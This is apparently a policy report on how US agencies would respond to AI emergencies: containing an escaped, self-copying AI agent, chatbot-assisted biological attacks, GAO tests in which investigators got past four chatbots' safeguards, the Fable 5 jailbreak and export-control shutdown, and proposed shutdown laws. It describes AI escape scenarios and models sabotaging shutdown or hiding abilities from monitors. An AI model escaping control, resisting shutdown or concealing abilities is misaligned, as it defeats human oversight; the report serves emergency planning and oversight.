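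Escalation means getting a problem to people who can act on it. Somani and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks took inconsistent approaches to it. The researchers wanted developers to set clear escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect employees who speak out. In the Hugging Face case, the warning of June 27 did not stop the run. An engineer who thinks the company is ignoring such a warning needs to know which official to call and that calling won't end their career.

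Containment is the hardest part. Somani and colleagues thought ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, would be essential but might not be enough. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. A few phone calls may end the emergency if an agent has two copies, but if it has 2,000 copies at 40 companies, all of the companies would need to act at about the same time, because any surviving copy could start again.

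Cloud companies would be the most important to contact because they can suspend a customer, disconnect a server or preserve a copy of its memory for investigators. The developer can contact them directly, and would probably be the first to do so because its staff know what to look for. The FBI could ask for their help as part of an investigation, and CISA could ask through its existing partnership with industry. Cloud companies' contracts usually allow them to suspend an account being used for hacking, so a well-supported request might be enough.

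Information about the customer is a more delicate matter. Federal privacy law restricts what a cloud company can voluntarily give the government. There is an exception for an emergency that involves a danger of death or serious injury, but it may be difficult to claim for an agent that has so far only rented servers. The company's lawyers would want to see the evidence, and on a Saturday night they might not get it quickly. (The next question, of course, is what the government could do if a company refused, which depends on its emergency powers.)

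Companies that run networks, including internet providers and the firms that manage web addresses, could also block traffic to servers known to hold a copy of the model. CISA is the natural agency to ask them, because its parent department is responsible for both the communications and information technology industries. The FBI has relevant experience from its frequent work with internet companies to cut off botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, from the criminals who control them. But an escaped model might not need a link to a controller, because each copy could make its own decisions. Blocking would then slow the copies' communication without stopping the copies themselves. It could also disrupt service for innocent customers who share the same addresses.

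Chip makers could help responders search for an escaped system, but they generally cannot switch off chips that somebody else owns. A company such as Nvidia may know who bought its most advanced chips, which would help responders list the places where a large model could run. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security already deals with the chip makers over export controls, so it would be a sensible office to request their sales records. Data centre operators could then check their own machines, but this might take days.

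If copies of the system were running abroad, American agencies would have to ask foreign governments and companies for help. The FBI and CISA could contact the investigators and network defenders they already know, while the secretary of state coordinated diplomacy. A friendly government might act within hours if it believed the evidence. An unfriendly one might suspect that the request was a pretext to look inside its data centres, or might want to keep the copy.

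All these requests would need to be consistent. If at 9pm the developer asked a cloud company to delete a server, and at 9:15 the FBI asked the company to preserve it, someone would have to decide which request to follow. In a significant cyber incident, the FBI and CISA would coordinate the timing through the procedures in PPD-41. In a less serious incident, the cloud company might have to decide for itself, without a good way to know what other cloud companies were about to do.

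The developer may not be available to help. Somani and colleagues point out that anyone can modify an open model and run it with little oversight. If an agent built on one started copying itself, the developer might be a Chinese company that had published the weights months earlier, and the person who set the agent running might be anonymous. Nobody would have logs of its earlier behaviour or a list of its credentials. The first report would probably come from a victim, who might describe the incident to CISA as an ordinary hack.

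## Do the plans for bioterrorism and other mass-casualty weapons cover AI-enabled attacks?

The government has planned for bioterrorism for more than twenty years. If somebody used a chatbot to help plan a biological attack (scenario B), the FBI and the health agencies would already know which part of the response each leads. But their published plan for deliberate biological attacks does not mention AI, so it assigns nobody to deal with the chatbot.

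### Who does what after an attack

Under FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) leads the public health and medical response to a major outbreak, whatever its cause. If officials suspect the outbreak was deliberate, the FBI leads the law enforcement response, and neither agency takes orders from the other. FEMA's *Biologically Derived Toxins Addendum to the Biological Incident Annex* (2025) adds guidance on poisons from living things, such as ricin.

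This division of labour is older than the annex. In the National Response Plan's *Terrorism Incident Law Enforcement and Investigation Annex* (2004), the attorney general had lead responsibility for criminal investigations, and the Defense, Energy and health departments had primary responsibility for parts of the work.

| Job | Main agency |
|---|---|
| Investigate the attack and prevent another | FBI |
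| Lead the public health and medical response | HHS, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) |
| Coordinate help for the people and places affected | FEMA |
| Supply nuclear and radiological experts | Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Supply chemical experts; clean up contaminated land | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Use most public health powers, such as local quarantine | State and local governments |

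The FBI has the same role after a chemical, nuclear or radiological attack, but the technical experts change. FEMA's annex for nuclear and radiological incidents generally assigns the technical lead based on where the material came from. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission leads for the power plants it licenses, and the EPA leads for material with no known owner.

The first sign of a biological attack may be patients with an unexplained illness. Only the FBI may lead the "threat credibility evaluation" that follows, and it can invite private companies to take part. If the threat is credible, the FBI activates the Weapons of Mass Destruction Strategic Group, a crisis team of several agencies that works from the FBI's operations centre. The team shares intelligence and tries to keep police and medical work from obstructing each other. A unit within the team, staffed by FEMA, advises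 on protecting the public.

The FBI and the CDC can also run a joint investigation. Health officials give agents laboratory results and the places where people may have been exposed, and agents tell health officials what they learn about the weapon. They are supposed to start sharing information before anyone has confirmed an attack, because a deliberate outbreak can look like a natural one.

HHS (2024) has its own response plan, which it updated in March 2026. The plan covers disasters that people cause by accident, on purpose or through a failure of technology, so it would still cover an outbreak if someone used a chatbot to help cause it.

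### Two offices that have lost ground

Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office used to be the department's main source of expertise on these attacks. It ran BioWatch, a network of detectors that sample the air for dangerous germs. In 2024, FedScoop described a report on AI in which the office recommended tighter access to high-risk scientific databases and standards for defining "unacceptably dangerous responses" from chatbots.

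In its 2026 budget request, however, DHS proposed dissolving the office and dividing its work among other parts of the department. Responders therefore can't rely on the 2023 annex to find out whom to call about a BioWatch alarm.

The White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy has also shrunk. Congress made it the president's principal adviser on pandemics and told it to clarify which agency does what and to run drills. Akash Wasil's essay *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, proposed these duties as a model for AI emergencies. But by mid-2025 the office had hardly any staff left, according to press reports. Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity work at the National Security Council, resigned that July.

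Neither office was meant to lead the response to an attack, so their decline doesn't change how HHS and the FBI divide responsibilities. It matters more for preparation, because a fully staffed pandemic office would have been well placed to notice that the biological annex needed to address AI.

### The case that the plans are enough

The argument for all-hazards planning applies well to medicine. A doctor treating anthrax needs to know which drugs work against it, but not whether the attacker learned to make it from a textbook, a colleague or a chatbot. The FBI also has plenty of experience finding out how a suspect prepared.

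Two recent attacks support this view. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and on avoiding the police, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A 16-year-old who attacked a school in Finland that May had spent months refining his plans with a chatbot. Investigators discovered the chatbot's role in both cases, but these were small attacks by one person and are weak evidence of how the system would cope with an epidemic.

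The existing plans also deal with simultaneous attacks and unfamiliar diseases, which people sometimes describe as gaps. In its plan for deliberate incidents, FEMA expects several attacks at once and allows for the responses to be at different stages. FEMA also anticipates engineered germs that escape the immune system or resist drugs, and warns that a new vaccine or treatment could take months or years.

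AI might make both problems more common. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the idea that weapon-makers need hands-on skills that are hard to learn from text. If they are right, more people could attempt an attack, and the country would need more laboratories, investigators and hospital beds, which choosing a lead agency for AI emergencies would not provide.

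The argument about treatment is weaker than it first appears, because the chatbot's records could contain medical information. If the attacker had asked how to make a germ resist a common antibiotic, doctors who knew this could choose another drug before laboratory tests were ready. FEMA already wants the FBI to tell health officials about drug resistance, but someone would first have to obtain the conversation.

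### What GAO's chatbot tests found

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested whether four of the most widely used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, would help plan an attack. GAO released the results in *Artificial Intelligence* on November 18. Investigators chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb intended to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each. They tested each chatbot once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), and did not warn the companies.

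All four chatbots produced a plan with a target and a method in less than 12 hours. Each chatbot refused a request, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. One company told GAO that about a third of its chatbot's responses to more than 300 prompts were refusals, a third were harmless answers and a third steered the user toward something less dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

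GAO checked the chatbots' attack plans by visiting sites and interviewing experts, including a bomb squad commander. The experts thought the attacks would work, though the investigators found some mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). GAO was concerned that the chatbots could turn existing information into a workable plan in hours rather than weeks or months.

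These results show that the safeguards could fail, but not how often that happens with ordinary users. GAO does not appear to have compared the chatbots with a group that used only a search engine, so the time saved is an estimate. Neither scenario was biological, and making a dangerous germ is a different problem from building a bomb.

The evidence on biology comes mainly from specialists. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes how an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before its release, and the chatbot told him how to plan a massacre. Relman's training allowed him to recognise a dangerous answer, but a beginner might not have been able to use it.

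GAO appears to have made no recommendations to federal agencies. The published replies came from the four companies, which all said they had improved their products since the tests. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester could get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but it could not verify GAO's findings and objected to comparisons between the models. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier versions.

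Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, plans a hearing on AI risks in January, when she takes over the Senate Homeland Security Committee. In March the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made a separate request that may be more useful to responders. It asked GAO to examine how law enforcement and intelligence agencies work with technology companies to limit terrorists' use of AI.

The most important finding for responders is probably how quickly someone can plan an attack with AI. The FBI often catches plotters while they are preparing, and a plan that takes an afternoon leaves fewer days to notice them, though they must still get the materials. The safeguards could help even when they fail to prevent the planning, because a company that suspends an account knows that the user may be planning an attack.

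AI companies pass some of these warnings on to law enforcement. OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). But each company largely decides for itself how worrying a conversation must be before it calls the FBI.

### A chatbot-assisted outbreak

Suppose hospitals in two states report an unusual illness. State health officials alert the CDC, the FBI judges the threat credible, and the two agencies begin a joint investigation. On the fifth day, agents search a suspect's apartment and find a laptop with parts of a conversation in which a chatbot seems to help him prepare the attack.

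The FBI would contact the developer, which could probably hand over the conversation without a warrant. Federal privacy law has an exception for emergencies, and it would be much easier to claim here than for an escaped agent because patients are already dying. The developer's lawyers could approve the request within an hour or two. The FBI would also ask the developer to preserve the records, normally for 90 days, and would probably get a warrant for the full account so that prosecutors could use it in court.

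HHS could also call the developer, but it has no similar power to demand a customer's conversations during an outbreak, so its doctors would depend on the FBI to pass on anything of medical value. The FBI should do this under the annex, but an agent reading a thousand pages of conversation may not recognise a medically important detail, so someone from the CDC should read the records the day they arrive.

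Even with the laptop, the FBI may have trouble identifying the model. Many apps run on another company's model, so the app's maker might know the customer's name while the model's developer holds the records of what the model did. A careful attacker might also have used several chatbots. Either way, the FBI would have to work out which companies to ask. Some of the records may no longer exist, because companies delete many conversations after a set period and some business customers pay for services that keep none.

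If investigators had no laptop and no suspect, the FBI might want every large developer to search its users' conversations for signs of the plot. A court order for such a search would be controversial because it would cover the conversations of millions of innocent people. The developers could instead search their own records and report only a close match. No agency is responsible for asking all of them to do this at once, or for giving them a description of the weapon that is precise enough to search with and safe enough to share.

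A microbiologist would then have to study the conversation to judge whether the chatbot's advice was correct, and an AI specialist would have to work out how the suspect got around the safeguards. The existing plan lets the FBI bring HHS scientists into its crisis team. Commerce's testers at CAISI would be the obvious AI specialists, but the annex was written before their centre existed and gives them no role.

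### Stopping the next attacker

The developer could close the suspect's account at once, although the FBI might want it left open if an accomplice were using it. The harder problem is that anyone else with access to the same model could repeat the suspect's trick that evening if it still works.

The developer could look for similar conversations and repair the safeguard, which might take days. In the meantime, it could block detailed questions about dangerous germs, limit them to approved scientists or withdraw the model. During an outbreak, withdrawing the model could slow the search for a treatment, because hospitals and vaccine researchers may be using it.

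Any senior official could ask the developer to restrict the model, and the developer would probably take a request from the FBI director, the HHS secretary, CAISI or the White House seriously. But no published plan assigns this job to any of them, so each might ask for something different. The FBI would focus on preventing a second attack and HHS on treating patients. If the developer refused, the government would have to find a legal power to compel it.

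Fixing one chatbot might not be enough. GAO's investigators used common techniques to get past the safeguards of all four companies, so a method that works on one company's model might well work on its competitors' models. Someone should warn the other developers before news of the method spreads. FEMA's plan calls for federal agencies to share information within two hours of a confirmed BioWatch alarm, but the agencies have no comparable arrangement for telling AI companies about a dangerous conversation. A proposed AI threat fusion centre would combine such warnings in one place and could also pass them to the companies.

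Officials would also need to be careful in their public announcements. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security, who coordinate warnings about terrorist threats, would want to reassure people that the government knew how the attack happened. But if they named the chatbot before its safeguards were fixed, they might send imitators to it.

All this assumes that an attack has already happened. In his essay, Wasil imagines a whistleblower who reveals a new technique for getting a deployed model to help create a biological weapon, leaving the government little time to act before the method becomes widely known. FEMA's annex includes a stage for threats that have not yet become attacks, but that stage suits cases where investigators suspect a group of planning one. In Wasil's scenario, there would be no suspect and no pathogen, only a flaw in a product that anybody could use.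 The FBI and HHS might reasonably conclude that there was nothing to investigate and nobody to treat.

### When nobody can withdraw the model

If the suspect had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on his own laptop, the developer would have no record of the conversation and no account to close. The FBI would have to recover the conversation from the laptop, and might find nothing if he had erased it properly. If he had used a company that runs open models for its customers, that company might have records, and the FBI could approach it as it would a developer.

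Sites such as Hugging Face could remove the model, perhaps at the FBI's request. This would make it slightly harder to find but would not affect copies that people already had. The original developer could release a safer version, but an attacker would keep using the old one.

The existing plans are closer to sufficient in this case, because responders can do little about the model itself and their best options would work against any biological attacker. HHS could tell hospitals what symptoms to look for and prepare its stockpiles of medicine, while the FBI could ask companies that make synthetic DNA to watch for suspicious orders. CAISI and government biologists could also test the model to find out which other weapons it might help somebody make, so that HHS could prepare for those too, but no published plan assigns them that work.

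The danger would also continue after the emergency response ended. Under FEMA's plan, the response has largely succeeded once local governments can meet people's needs and investigators have identified the attackers and held them to account. The FBI could then dissolve its crisis team while thousands of people still had copies of the model the attackers used.

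## Which emergency powers could the government use?

If a developer refused to withdraw a dangerous model, or a cloud company refused to disconnect a server, the government would need legal authority to force it to comply. Congress has passed no law that plainly lets a federal official order an American company to shut down an AI model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two models offline in a single evening with a letter about exports, and no court ever ruled on whether that was lawful.

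### The main powers

Congress wrote most of the relevant laws for hurricanes, wars, sanctions or ordinary hacking. An official can use a power only if the facts fit its trigger, so the table quotes the laws, court rules and regulations directly.

| Power | Trigger | Who holds it | What it allows | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford Act | Federal help is "needed to supplement State and local efforts", for example to save lives | President, usually after a governor asks | Money, supplies and federal staff | No power over private companies |
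| National Emergencies Act | The president declares an emergency, which the act does not define | President | Switches on emergency powers in other laws | Grants no power of its own; lapses after a year without renewal |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from "outside the United States" | President, who usually delegates it | Block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest | Purely domestic threats; most exchanges of information; tariffs |
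| Defense Production Act | The president thinks an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | President, who has delegated it to several departments | Put government orders first; allocate materials, services and facilities | Needs extra findings to control a civilian market; Congress must keep renewing it |
| Communications Act, section 706 | For wired networks, a "state or threat of war"; for radio, also a "national emergency" | President | Close or take over communications facilities | Government must pay the owners; may not reach data centres |
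| Export controls | An "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach foreign military intelligence, among other grounds | Commerce Department | Require a licence before a company exports an item or shares it with a foreigner | Americans can keep using the item at home |
| CISA emergency directive | A "substantial threat to the information security of an agency" | Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA | Order civilian federal agencies to protect or disconnect their systems | Does not bind private companies, states or the military |
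| Declaration of a significant cyber incident | An incident has happened or is "likely to occur imminently", and other resources are probably insufficient | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the National Cyber Director | Opens a response fund; CISA coordinates the help | No power to compel; ends after 120 days without renewal |
| Grid-emergency order | The president identifies a "grid security emergency" in writing | Energy Secretary | Order emergency measures to protect the grid | 15 days at a time; must serve the grid's reliability |
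| Warrant for remote access | Probable cause, plus a hidden location or hacked computers in "five or more districts" | Federal judge, at the Justice Department's request | Search computers remotely and remove malicious code | Needs a suspected crime; generally covers only computers in the US |
| Military cyber operation | The military acts "when appropriately authorized to do so" | President and defence secretary, through Cyber Command | Disrupt computers abroad | Other laws restrict military law enforcement at home |

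A presidential declaration of national emergency has limited effect on its own. Under the National Emergencies Act, the president must name the other laws whose emergency powers he wants to use, and Congress wrote few if any of those laws with AI in mind.

A Stafford Act declaration mostly brings aid, so it would help a city without power but wouldn't help the FBI get a server switched off. If an AI agent caused a blackout, the president might be unable to declare a "major disaster", because an event caused by people or machines qualifies only if it is a "fire, flood, or explosion". He could declare an "emergency" instead, without waiting for a governor to request it if the main responsibility is federal. Emergency aid is initially capped at $5 million, but the president can exceed the cap.

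The Homeland Security Secretary's declaration suits an AI emergency better because it does not require damage to have happened already. The secretary could arguably use it on the day someone steals a model, before the thief attacks anyone. Congress gave the fund behind the declaration $100 million over five years. That would pay for plenty of specialists to clean up hospital networks, but it could run out quickly if an AI agent were spreading across the country.

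CISA can issue emergency directives quickly, and they can cover systems that contractors run for an agency. If a developer lost control of a model, CISA could order civilian agencies to disconnect from the developer's service the same day, but it could only advise banks and power companies to do so.

### Acting against the copies

IEEPA, the usual basis for sanctions, suits scenario A because the thief is foreign. The president could freeze the thief's property and forbid American cloud companies to rent computers to the thief. He might not need to declare a new national emergency, since President Obama declared one over foreign hacking in 2015 and his successors have renewed it. The law fits scenario C badly if an American model escapes from an American developer, at least until somebody abroad is running the copies.

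A warrant is probably the best tool for removing copies of an AI from hacked computers inside the United States. In 2021 the FBI used one to delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of email servers. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed Chinese malware from about 4,200 American computers. A judge can approve a warrant by phone, so agents could remove the copies within hours if they knew what to look for.

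The special rule for hacked computers would not cover a server that an AI agent had rented and paid for. The FBI could seek an ordinary warrant to seize the server, but it would need probable cause to believe that somebody had committed a crime. That could become harder to show once investigators learn that the AI agent acted without instructions, because they may have no suspect whose intent they can describe to a judge.

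Cyber Command could attack copies of the AI on servers abroad, although the host country might object. It would have much less freedom to act against copies in the United States, because the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of troops to enforce the law there. Its specialists could still give the FBI advice and equipment.

### Commerce's letter to Anthropic

The only time the government has forced a leading AI model offline, it used export controls. Horizon Launchpad points out that neither the executive order nor the security memorandum of early June mentioned export controls or gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a task. Within two weeks, BIS played a central role in forcing the model offline.

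Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos or Fable models or sharing them with any "foreign person", including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received the order at 5:21pm on June 12. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

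The reason was a jailbreak by Amazon researchers, who got around Fable 5's safeguards, used it to find software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

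Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends these letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The Anthropic letter was broader than any previous one.

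The law firm Mayer Brown examined the letter's two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep items away from foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown thought the models' hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but it saw two serious legal problems:

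- BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting somebody use cloud software remotely was not an export, because no software or source code changed hands. Anthropic's customers used the models in just this way. Congress is also considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have the power.
- The regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. No one had used it before to justify a licence requirement covering every foreigner in the world.

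In a letter of June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, also questioned whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler said in July that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the same interagency process as licences, and that Commerce's letter had not.

A court might have settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, which builds tools for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued the US government on June 23, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). But Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the controls on June 30. Legion then dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer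 Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

The models had been offline for 18 days. To bring them back online, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases and report malicious activity. It also trained a filter that blocked the particular jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

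### Could an official order a shutdown within hours?

In practice, the government could probably act quickly to restrict a model that a company offers to the public. Commerce could send another letter immediately. The developer would likely obey before suing, because violating export controls can be a crime and even an urgent lawsuit takes days. Kessler warned at the House hearing that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose developers ignore the voluntary testing process, according to S&P Global.

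An export order would be much less effective against a model that a company uses only internally, like the OpenAI research system mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The company could comply by barring its foreign employees from the model while its American employees kept using it. Even for a public model, the June letter caused a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. A developer that checked passports could keep serving its American customers.

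The government would probably use the Defense Production Act to stop a model entirely. The act lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence, which Congress has defined to include protecting critical infrastructure. Under Commerce Department regulations, an allocation order can require a company to stop producing something or to use a facility for a different purpose. The president could therefore order a developer to stop running a dangerous model and use its computers to find and fix software flaws instead. The act also protects companies from liability for obeying an order, which could be important to a cloud company worried that a customer it disconnects will sue.

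If a foreign government were behind the attack, IEEPA would add the power to "prevent or prohibit" the use of property in which a foreigner has "any interest". Large AI developers have foreign investors and customers, so officials could argue that this power covers most of the developers' property. A president who saw a threat of war could also try to close a data centre under section 706, by arguing that its network equipment is a facility for wire communication.

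The argument against all this begins with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential concurrence that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the president defies Congress's will. The steel seizure failed partly because Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided against it.

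A shutdown order without a clear statute would probably fall in the uncertain middle between powers Congress has granted and powers it has denied. Congress has not rejected a shutdown power for AI. But several members have introduced bills to create one, and a developer's lawyers would argue that these bills would be unnecessary if the president already had the power.

They would also cite *Learning Resources v. Trump*. In February 2026, six of the nine justices held in that case that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. Three of the six also relied on the principle that a president needs clear authorization from Congress to use a power of great economic importance. Switching off a model with hundreds of millions of users is also a major economic step, and the Defense Production Act does not mention recalling software.

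The tariff ruling might not greatly weaken the legal case for a shutdown order under IEEPA. The justices considered whether a power to regulate includes a power to tax, whereas a shutdown is a prohibition, which IEEPA explicitly mentions. If an American model escaped on its own, IEEPA's requirement of a foreign threat would be a harder obstacle. The Defense Production Act has no such requirement, but it is mainly about supplying things the country needs, and a judge might not accept that "allocating" a data centre includes turning part of it off.

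On balance, the government would have a reasonable legal case for ordering a domestic shutdown, but a weaker one than it would want. If an AI agent were attacking hospitals, a judge would probably hesitate to block the order immediately. An order based on a theoretical risk would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

Cutting the power to a data centre is harder still. The Energy Secretary's grid-emergency orders can apply to users of critical electrical equipment, and the definition of a grid emergency includes a "malicious act using electronic communication". The secretary could plausibly order a utility to disconnect a data centre if an AI agent there were attacking the grid, but if the agent were attacking banks, the order would have little to do with the grid's reliability. An older power over electricity shortages concerns connecting and delivering electricity, so it helps even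 less.

Cutting power to a data centre might not work quickly, since most large ones have batteries and diesel generators. It could also disrupt service for thousands of innocent customers, perhaps including the hospitals that officials were trying to protect. Asking the operator to disconnect particular machines would be quicker and do less damage.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The courts have addressed another 2026 dispute over national security and AI in more detail. In February the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused to accept restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

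A supply chain risk designation shuts a supplier out of government work, but the company can still serve other customers. In August a federal judge in Northern California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge also wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics of the government (Dent, 2026, *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*).

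On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a parallel designation under a different law. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that the judges were divided. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

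These cases are weak evidence about a shutdown order, because governments have much more freedom to choose their own suppliers than to close a business. But they show that it is hard to predict whether judges will accept a national security claim. In an emergency, a developer that expects to win in court might be slower to cooperate.

### Proposals for a shutdown power

On November 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations under which the state could "order an immediate shutdown in an emergency" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input. The announcement does not define an emergency or name the official who would order a shutdown.

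The proposal has a realistic chance of becoming law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The law would matter well beyond California because most leading American developers are based there. If it passes, a state official could have a clearer power to shut down a frontier model than any federal official.

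The most detailed shutdown proposal in Congress is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, according to Roll Call (2026). The homeland security secretary would decide after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce Secretary. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

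Tom's Hardware describes whom the bill covers: companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. They would also have to report four kinds of incident within 15 days:

- A model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
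- A model sabotages a lawful instruction to shut down.
- A model hides an ability from the people monitoring it.
- The developer loses control of a model.

Only the first of these requires any harm, so the government would learn of some incidents early enough for a shutdown to help. The third may be too broad, since a model could hide an ability in a laboratory test without endangering anyone outside. The bill concerns developers, so a cloud company with an escaped copy of a model on its servers, or a thief who had stolen one, would probably not have to obey a shutdown order.

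The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a similar power to the Commerce Department, under a new official responsible for AI security. This emergency authority applies to catastrophic risks, which the bill defines much as California's law does, as material risks that a model will contribute to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The July text also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because a catastrophic risk is already only a possibility, an official could argue that any model with a material chance of causing a disaster already meets this definition.

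The bill defines an incident more broadly than California's current law does. A theft of model weights or a loss of control would qualify even if nobody died. An updated version from November would add penalties for near misses, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

On November 19, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would provide "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Like Newsom's recommendations, the outline does not yet define the terms that are hardest to define.

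### Could officials misuse it?

The events of 2026 give critics of a shutdown power good reasons to worry. A judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Four months after the designation, Commerce took two of Anthropic's models offline over abilities that a competitor's model shared. Just Security noted that some people suspected the government was singling Anthropic out. The risk evaluation that Kessler described may have been sound, but outsiders have no good way to check because Commerce didn't publish its evidence.

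An honest official could also make a harmful mistake. Anthropic argued that the government would essentially halt new releases across the industry if it recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak. A shutdown also takes the model away from defenders. When the June order took effect, allied countries lost tools they had been using for cyber defence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

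But these abuses and mistakes happened without a shutdown law. Officials who believe they face an emergency will look for an existing power to use, and the one they found in June had few safeguards. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion and so is not neutral, points out that Lutnick's final letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

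Defined triggers would be the most useful protection. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues suggested identifying in advance the "red lines" that would activate an emergency plan. A good trigger is something people can observe, such as a model copying its weights to an outside server, because officials and the developer can argue about evidence rather than the meaning of "danger". A precise list will miss something, so Congress could allow orders outside the list but require a higher official to sign them, perhaps the president personally.

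A time limit would also help, and existing law has models for one. If the June letter had expired after 15 days, as a grid-emergency order does, Commerce would have had to justify renewing it. In a true emergency, even a few days might be enough to contain the agent or persuade a judge to extend the order.

Courts should usually review a shutdown after it takes effect, because waiting for a hearing could make it come too late. But a short order may end before a judge can rule, as happened with Legion's lawsuit, and the government could then repeat the same mistake with another company. Congress could let a company continue its case after the order ends and recover its losses if the order was unjustified. It could also require the agency to give Congress its evidence within a week or two, in secret if necessary.

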